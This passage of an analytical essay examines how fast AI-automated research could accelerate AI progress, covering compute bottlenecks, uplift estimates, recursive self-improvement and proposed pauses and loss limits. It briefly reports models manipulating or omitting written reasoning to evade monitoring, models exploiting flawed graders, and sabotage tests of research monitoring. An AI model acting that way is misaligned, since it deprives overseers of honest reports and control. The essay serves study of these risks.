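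But research may need experiments close to the size of the best models. If frontier training runs and a company's experiment compute both grow tenfold, the company can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimate, counting experiments of this size instead of raw compute. The cost of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

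So the answer is at one extreme or the other, depending on whether experiments must grow as frontier models do. I would not put much weight on either number, especially the second.

Whitfill and Wu had almost no figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the data can't show whether companies ran fewer of them as they got more expensive, which would indicate a higher elasticity. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the assumption could make their second estimate badly wrong.

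Other evidence comes from researchers' impressions. Most researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected the time that experiments take to be the main constraint if AI made thinking abundant. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the program would be about five times faster with ten times the compute. Since 10^0.7 is about 5, that guess implies a weight of 0.7 on compute and 0.3 on labor.

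*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses a similar weight on compute, about two thirds, and proposes a better way to find out how much compute matters. A company could give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they achieve.

### How much labor a doubling needs

Cotra works backward from doubled progress to the researcher uplift that would explain it:

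1. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the compute multipliers have to supply the whole acceleration, so they must grow more than twice as fast. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3 times as fast.
2. The size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain, so Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times.
3. Finding multipliers takes labor and experiment compute. With equal weights, output grows with the square root of labor, so labor has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
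4. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before. AI therefore has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra estimates, the uplift may have to be about 10x.

The range in the first step follows if multipliers used to supply between half and two thirds of progress. If they supplied half, we can count one unit of progress a year from training compute and one from multipliers. Doubling progress would require four units a year. Training compute still supplies only one, so multipliers must supply three.

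The last step is a judgment call, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. The result is close to the 12x that employees report, but this is weak confirmation because a calculation that allows anything from 4x to 10x could also have matched the 4x from Anthropic's March poll.

AI may not have caused the whole doubling either. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's figures as a 1.7x acceleration due to AI. Under the first and third steps, that acceleration requires multipliers to grow 2.05 to 2.4 times as fast and labor to rise by a factor of 4.2 to 5.8.

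The weights matter even more. This table gives the labor needed for different weights, before any allowance for harder ideas.

| Weight on labor | Multipliers grow 2x as fast | 2.5x as fast | 3x as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10x | 21x | 39x |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4x | 6.3x | 9x |
| 0.55 (Redwood Research) | 3.5x | 5.3x | 7.4x |
| 0.7 | 2.7x | 3.7x | 4.8x |

Redwood Research prefers a labor weight of 0.55 but finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and that range alone moves the answer from under 3x to almost 40x. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling its progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing. If that uplift was the 4x from its poll, doubling would take about 40x, which Redwood Research doubts. Under Redwood's split between methods and training compute, 40x corresponds to a labor weight of about 0.25. At that weight, even a 1.7x acceleration would take an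 uplift of about 18x, more than employees now report.

All of these figures also assume that experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. If it rose in proportion to labor, as Tadepalli suggests, no squaring is needed, and 2 to 3 times the labor is enough. This assumption affects the answer more than most disputes about the weights do, and Anthropic could settle whether it holds by publishing how much compute its experiments use.

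How much METR's finding reveals about bottlenecks also depends on whether labor alone sped up. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a doubling of progress from extra labor rules out the strongest bottleneck views, though compute could still hold research back later. The arithmetic supports this. With equal weights on labor and compute and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, unlimited labor could only double research output, but doubling progress requires 2.5x to 3x as much output. If experiment compute sped up too, however, progress could have doubled even if labor and compute are strong complements.

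### From eight times the code to research output

Kwa instead starts with the eightfold rise in code per Anthropic engineer. With half of researchers' time originally spent on coding, the simplest version of the formula gave 8^0.5, or 2.83x. To see how much this result depends on the formula, Kwa uses the general form with code and other work as the two inputs, so σ now measures how easily code can replace thinking, writing and meetings.

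Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much faster each hour of coding has become. But σ also determines how researchers should divide their time, so for any given σ, only one coding speedup (g) is compatible with eight times the code:

8 = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

U is the researcher uplift. Some of Kwa's solutions are below.

| Elasticity (σ) | Coding speedup (g) | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
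|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

Kwa rejects the first row because researchers at Anthropic surely spend more than 3.5 percent of their time coding. At σ = 0, code output could at most double, so the eightfold rise is evidence that code and other work are not strict complements.

The uplift barely changes from row to row, partly by coincidence. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the estimate disappears when code output has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to the factor of 8 used here. The method will become less reliable as output grows. At thirty times the original code, the same formulas give 5.5x for σ = 1 but only 3.5x for σ = 0.5.

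A more serious objection is that the new code may be less useful than the old. Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, said in comments on a draft that a 2x uplift was plausible for a single researcher, but that Kwa had inferred too much from one metric. If AI writes 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and about half of the code has very little value, the eightfold rise amounts to roughly 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6x, close to Redwood Research's estimate of 1.55x. Rush also questioned which employees the figure covers.

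Kwa argues convincingly that wordier code can't explain most of the rise in code output. Output was 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025, then 5.8 times, then 8 times, and AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that rise. This doesn't settle how valuable the extra code is, because easier coding also encourages people to build things they hardly need. Kwa thinks only very large effects of this kind could bring the uplift below 2x.

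An uplift of 2.83x would still not double the pace of progress. With Redwood Research's weights, it makes the search for better methods 1.77 times as fast, and Kwa calculates that doubling the speed of that search would take an uplift of about 3.5x. The overall speedup is smaller because some progress comes from training compute. If compute supplies a third of progress, an uplift of 2.83x makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast, and doubling its pace would take an uplift of 5.3x.

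### Getting more from scarce chips

Companies can ease a compute shortage by adding more compute. Kwa puts compute growth at threefold a year, which by itself raises research output by about 1.6x a year (3^0.45). But companies can't easily get chips faster than suppliers make them, so they also try to learn more from the chips they have. Doing so replaces compute with labor, so a good estimate of the elasticity would already include these savings.

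Agents can prevent failed runs. In Amazon's work on book recommendations, 18 percent of the expensive experiments failed for technical reasons. If those runs used as much compute as the others, preventing failures could provide at most 22 percent more useful compute, which with equal weights means about 10 percent more research output. Bugs that let a run finish with a misleading result may waste more, but they are harder to find.

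Choosing better experiments has more potential. On TasteVal, the test of research judgment, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the human experts' scores with 2.3 times less compute. If that held across a company's research, it would have the same effect as multiplying the experiment compute by 2.3, which would increase research output to about 1.5 times its current level. But TasteVal's tasks were small and mostly had a known score, unlike much real research.

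Smaller runs could save the most compute. If a run at a thousandth of full size predicted the full-size result, a company could test a thousand ideas with the compute that one full-size run takes. Whitfill and Wu include this in their model and point out that a fixed saving doesn't change the elasticity. It reduces the compute needed for every experiment once, but the small runs still have to grow as frontier models grow. For further savings, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs.

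Researchers who rely on small runs can also miss methods whose benefits grow with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of a model for each token, might be 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A researcher who saw only the small run could easily drop the design.

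More efficient training methods also reduce the compute that experiments need, but a company usually applies the same methods to its next frontier model. Both kinds of run then get more out of each chip, and the company can run the same number of near-frontier experiments as before. It could run more only if it let the frontier model grow more slowly.

Finally, running the agents takes compute, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats as a separate input that can also become scarce. If a company moves a fifth of its experiment compute to running agents, that loss on its own cuts research output by about 11 percent, assuming equal weights on labor and experiment compute. The agents then have to add 25 percent to the company's effective labor to make up the loss.

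## Whether the gains can feed on themselves

An AI that speeds up research helps build a better AI, which may speed up research even more. Whether this loop runs away depends mostly on whether each round of improvement takes less time than the one before.

### A jump, a faster pace or a rising pace

Suppose a company improves its methods at a steady rate because it hires enough people each year to make up for ideas getting harder to find. It then gets an AI tool that doubles everyone's output but never improves. Progress is twice as fast at first, but the researchers also use up the easier ideas sooner. By the time the company has doubled its staff through its usual hiring, progress is only a third faster than before the tool arrived, and after the next doubling it is only a seventh faster. The company stays ahead of where it would have been without the tool, but its rate of progress falls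 almost to what it was before.

The pace will stay doubled only if the tool keeps improving, and it will rise only if the tool improves fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of new ideas. Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before for roughly a year, which is too short to tell whether the pace is holding or rising.

### Diminishing returns as a number

Researchers summarize this race between better AI and harder ideas with a number called r. It is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research anyone has done so far, doubles once:

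software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

Software efficiency is how much a company gets out of a fixed set of chips. Suppose AI does all the research and the company gets no new hardware. The length of each doubling then follows in three steps:

1. To double software efficiency, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the previous one.
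2. After each doubling, the same chips do twice as much research per month.
3. Dividing the extra work by the extra speed gives the time for each doubling, relative to the one before: 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1).

If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much work as the last, but the AI workforce is twice as productive, so it takes 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and 1.35 times as long as the last. The table shows how these times add up if the first doubling takes six months.

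| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35x as long | 20 months | 27 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89x as long | 3.8 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.71x as long | 1.5 months | 1.7 years |

If r stays above 1, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time, which is impossible. There must be a limit to what a chip can do, so r has to fall at some point, but a thousandfold gain before then would still be enormous.

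The formula also assumes that people do none of the research, that r stays constant, that every gain in efficiency makes the AI workforce proportionally more productive, and that nobody has to wait for experiments or training runs. The last assumption is clearly too optimistic. If the largest training runs take three or four months, a company can't train a new frontier model for every six-week doubling unless the runs also get shorter.

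### Estimating r from the past

If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles 1.2 times a year while research effort doubles once, r is 1.2.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this comparison, measuring research effort by the number of human researchers in the field. It finds that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which would put r above 1. In that case, the first AI systems able to do all of AI development might produce much better ones within months, even on fixed hardware.

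The data behind estimates of r are weak, because r depends directly on very uncertain estimates of past algorithmic progress. Measuring research input by the number of researchers also credits them with all the progress that came from their chips.

For example, suppose experiment compute tripled every year while the number of researchers doubled. Tripling is 1.58 doublings, so with equal weights on labor and compute, research effort grew by 1.29 doublings a year, instead of the 1 you get from counting researchers alone. That lowers r from 1.2 to 0.93, which is enough to change the estimate from speeding up to slowing down.

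Some past gains may also be impossible to repeat on fixed hardware, because the two largest gains Gundlach and colleagues identified increased as models grew.

I think the fairest summary is that r could easily be on either side of 1.

### Waiting for chips and for people

Even if r is above 1, fixed hardware can stop the loop from speeding up, because AI researchers also need compute for experiments. With equal weights on labor and experiment compute, twice the AI labor gives only 1.41 times the research output. At an r of 1.2, each doubling takes 1.78 times as much research output as the last, so it takes 1.26 times as long. For the doublings to get shorter, r would have to be above 2.

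There are two ways around this. First, more efficient training reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers can keep learning from small models of a fixed size, the number of experiments they can run doubles whenever software efficiency doubles, and the original formula applies again. Second, better software can make the AI researchers smarter as well as more numerous. If each doubling of efficiency quadrupled the effective amount of AI labor, research output would double even with a fixed number of chips.

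Work that only people can do is a harder limit. Suppose people still have to do 5 percent of the original work and AI does the rest almost instantly. By Amdahl's law, research can then be at most 20 times as fast. Once research reaches that limit, better AI no longer speeds it up, and at an r of 1.2 each doubling takes 1.78 times as long as the last. The loop can start speeding up again only if AI takes over the remaining work.

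Companies keep buying chips, which can make progress much faster without making it keep accelerating. Suppose r is 1, labor and compute have equal weights, compute triples every year, and the human staff doubles every two years. Software efficiency then doubles about once a year. If AI takes over all the research, its workforce grows with both the number of chips and the efficiency of the software. The pace then rises to about 3.2 doublings a year, three times the old pace, and stays there. A company could mistake this acceleration for the start of an explosion.

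### What forecasters expect

METR's finding that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year is the strongest recent evidence for a rising pace. According to Mowshowitz, METR also saw no strong diminishing returns, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The finding doesn't show that r is above 1. Even with an r of 0.7, progress wouldn't stop. Each doubling would take about a third longer than the last, which would be hard to notice within a year.

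Cotra goes further, saying that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything, within a year. She thinks it is reasonable to assume by default that better models will speed up researchers more and more. But the extrapolation depends heavily on the acceleration compounding, and by her own argument, AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace.

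Others reach similar dates by extending Anthropic's data on how much research AI leads. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projects that Claude will lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The share has risen so quickly that this isn't a wild extrapolation. But AI probably takes over the tasks that are easiest to hand over first, so the last few percent could take much longer.

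Forecasters have also been too cautious recently. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Underestimating this year's speed is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of a slowdown, but it is weak evidence about r.

In June, Anthropic described three possible futures. In the first, the trend stalls because research judgment doesn't improve with scale or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, AI does most of the development while people choose directions and judge results. In the third, AI systems design and build their successors, and the pace depends on how much compute they have and how efficiently they use it. Anthropic thought the first was unlikely and the second was the most likely on current evidence.

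The company also argued that progress would compound even if Claude never developed good research judgment, because people could spend their time on the small share of work that sets direction. This seems too strong, because the speedup, though very large, would stop growing if that share stayed fixed. At 5 percent, the limit is again 20 times the labor, which gives about 4.5 times the research output if labor and experiment compute have equal weights and compute doesn't increase.

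### Why the evidence doesn't settle it

Participants in the 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe mostly fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off earlier. They often misunderstood each other because they had different ideas of how automation works.

In one scenario, AI automates more and more of the research and each gain helps produce the next, until researchers are working 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as fast. In another, automation spreads too, but the discoveries are too small to sustain the acceleration. Some participants expected a few hard-to-automate tasks to limit the overall speed, as in Amdahl's law. Others thought that progress would keep creating new kinds of work that only people could do, so people would remain central even if research moved very fast.

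People who expect AI progress to explode and people who doubt it can each explain away the other side's evidence. Skeptics could see a basic lack of intelligence when models had trouble using a mouse and keyboard, but the problem could also be blamed on the software tools. When models automated more tasks, those expecting an explosion could see its start, while skeptics could reply that these tasks were unusually easy to describe and check.

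As of 2026, agents do a large share of the engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI, but the reviewers of the shadow evaluations still rejected both papers. Skeptics such as Kapoor and Narayanan think agents still lack the ability to do open-ended research. In *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, strong coding agents develop into research agents with a better understanding of experiments. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* identifies this step as a key assumption of the forecast.

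The skeptics' argument requires only that open-ended work matters a lot and stays difficult for agents longer than other research work does. It could hold even if agents eventually become good at research. Failed projects by last summer's models are better evidence that open-ended work matters a lot than that it will stay difficult for longer.

The workshop's participants agreed that an explosion was possible and that governments should prepare for it, but they disagreed about how quickly it would matter outside AI companies. An AI that is excellent at AI research might still need a lot of data and trial and error to become good at other work, such as developing materials. Anthropic makes a similar point about medicine, since no amount of intelligence can reveal today what a drug does over several decades.

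### Companies can slow down on purpose

Even if the loop could technically run away, it may not, because companies can limit it. OpenAI has already done this: it paused some reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026 and restricted its Astra models in August, though most of the compute that Astra lost went to other models.

Restricting Astra therefore reduced one risk much more than it reduced the company's total research. If a company moves chips from a restricted model to experiments, it may find new methods faster. To slow the loop, a company would have to leave the chips idle or use them for something that doesn't make AI more capable, such as safety research or serving customers.

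In an essay on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that their essay doesn't name an outside body to verify such a pause.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects safety to become a bottleneck. Companies watch for misbehavior partly by reading the reasoning that models write out, but newer models can manipulate that reasoning or do complex tasks without writing any. Kahn reports that Pachocki therefore expects progress to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring, and hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. If people need three months to decide whether each new model is safe to use in research, each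 generation will take at least three months, however large r is.

Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing quickly is that smarter models may be needed to build defenses against other AI. Kahn calls this argument circular, and it also gives every company a reason to keep going while the others slow down. In September, OpenAI wrote that its reasons for automating research did not necessarily mean it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement.

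Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. For that to work, companies in several countries would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. They would also need a way to detect cheating, and a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A single company can pause immediately, but Anthropic thinks this would mainly change who is in the lead.

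### Limiting pretraining loss

In November, Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss as a common measure for such agreements. Companies would commit not to go below a certain loss until they had reached a concrete safety milestone, such as a replacement for monitoring written reasoning, and would then agree on the next limit. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss would also cover gains from more efficient methods, which matters if AI is finding those methods faster.

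The companies would first need comparable measurements. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so under a simple limit on loss per token, Anthropic would appear closer to the limit than it was. Measuring loss per byte on a shared set of test documents would solve most of this.

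Cheating is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss on any text containing one but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that, but a company could use a subtler trick, such as training on data that raises the measured loss in a way that is hard to undo. The auditors would need access to the training code and data, and would sometimes have to train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

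A limit on loss also doesn't stop researchers from finding better methods. Suppose that during a one-year limit, a company finds improvements equivalent to tripling its compute. When the limit ends, it can use them all at once and catch up quickly, or someone could steal them in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on better pretraining methods. They still support the proposal without that restriction, because the benefit of the extra time may outweigh the harm from the later burst of progress.

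The largest gap in a limit on pretraining loss is that it doesn't cover improvements made after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 near GPT-4's level would have allowed most of the company's progress over that time. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through further training alone.

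Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has warned that companies facing such a limit would invest more in reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. That concern is reasonable, since models learn to exploit flawed graders during reinforcement learning.

At a fixed loss, models with downloadable weights improved about half as fast as the best such models did overall. Ivanov concludes from this that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, if the same holds for the leading closed models.

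"At most" is not a strict bound, because at the low end of Ivanov's confidence interval a limit would cut progress by almost two thirds. Later training may also depend on better pretrained models, and if it does, gains at a fixed loss would eventually stop. But companies under a limit would have more chips and researchers available for reinforcement learning, which would raise the figure.

### Measurements that would track the loop

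*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measurements. Some track automation and the speed of progress, and others track the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

| Measurement | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Whether AI could do the work |
| People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still add anything |
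| Tests with AI told to sabotage research | How often the company's monitoring catches it |
| Tests for misaligned behavior | How much oversight the models need |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | How fast software is improving |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Which teams AI helps most |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still choose the direction |
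| How researchers spend their time | Whether they have time to check AI's work |
| Defects in AI-made code and analyses | How much gets past reviewers |
| Attempts by AI to subvert real research | Whether the need for oversight is growing |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether AI is replacing people |
| Division of compute between activities | How much goes to running AI researchers |
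| Compute's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labor |
| Actions AI may take without approval | How much freedom it has in practice |

None of these measures r directly, but a company could estimate r by combining three of them. The yearly fall in required compute gives the growth in software efficiency, while changes in the number of researchers and the division of compute give much of the growth in research effort. The company would also have to measure how much research its AI systems do, and measuring this gets harder as they take over more of the work. If software efficiency kept growing faster than total research effort while the company's hardware grew slowly, that would be much better evidence of a self-sustaining loop than another high benchmark score.

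Chan and colleagues think companies could fairly easily report their headcount, how they divide their compute, and what share of their spending goes to compute. Tracing defects back to the amount of oversight each piece of work received would take the most effort. Because much of this information is commercially sensitive, they suggest that companies report some of it confidentially to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. Outside groups can already make rough estimates of headcount and compute use from public sources.

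Toner and colleagues suggest signs that could help distinguish between the workshop's competing views. If researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do, people will probably remain central. Companies could also report how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed, which would show how far managers trust its research judgment.
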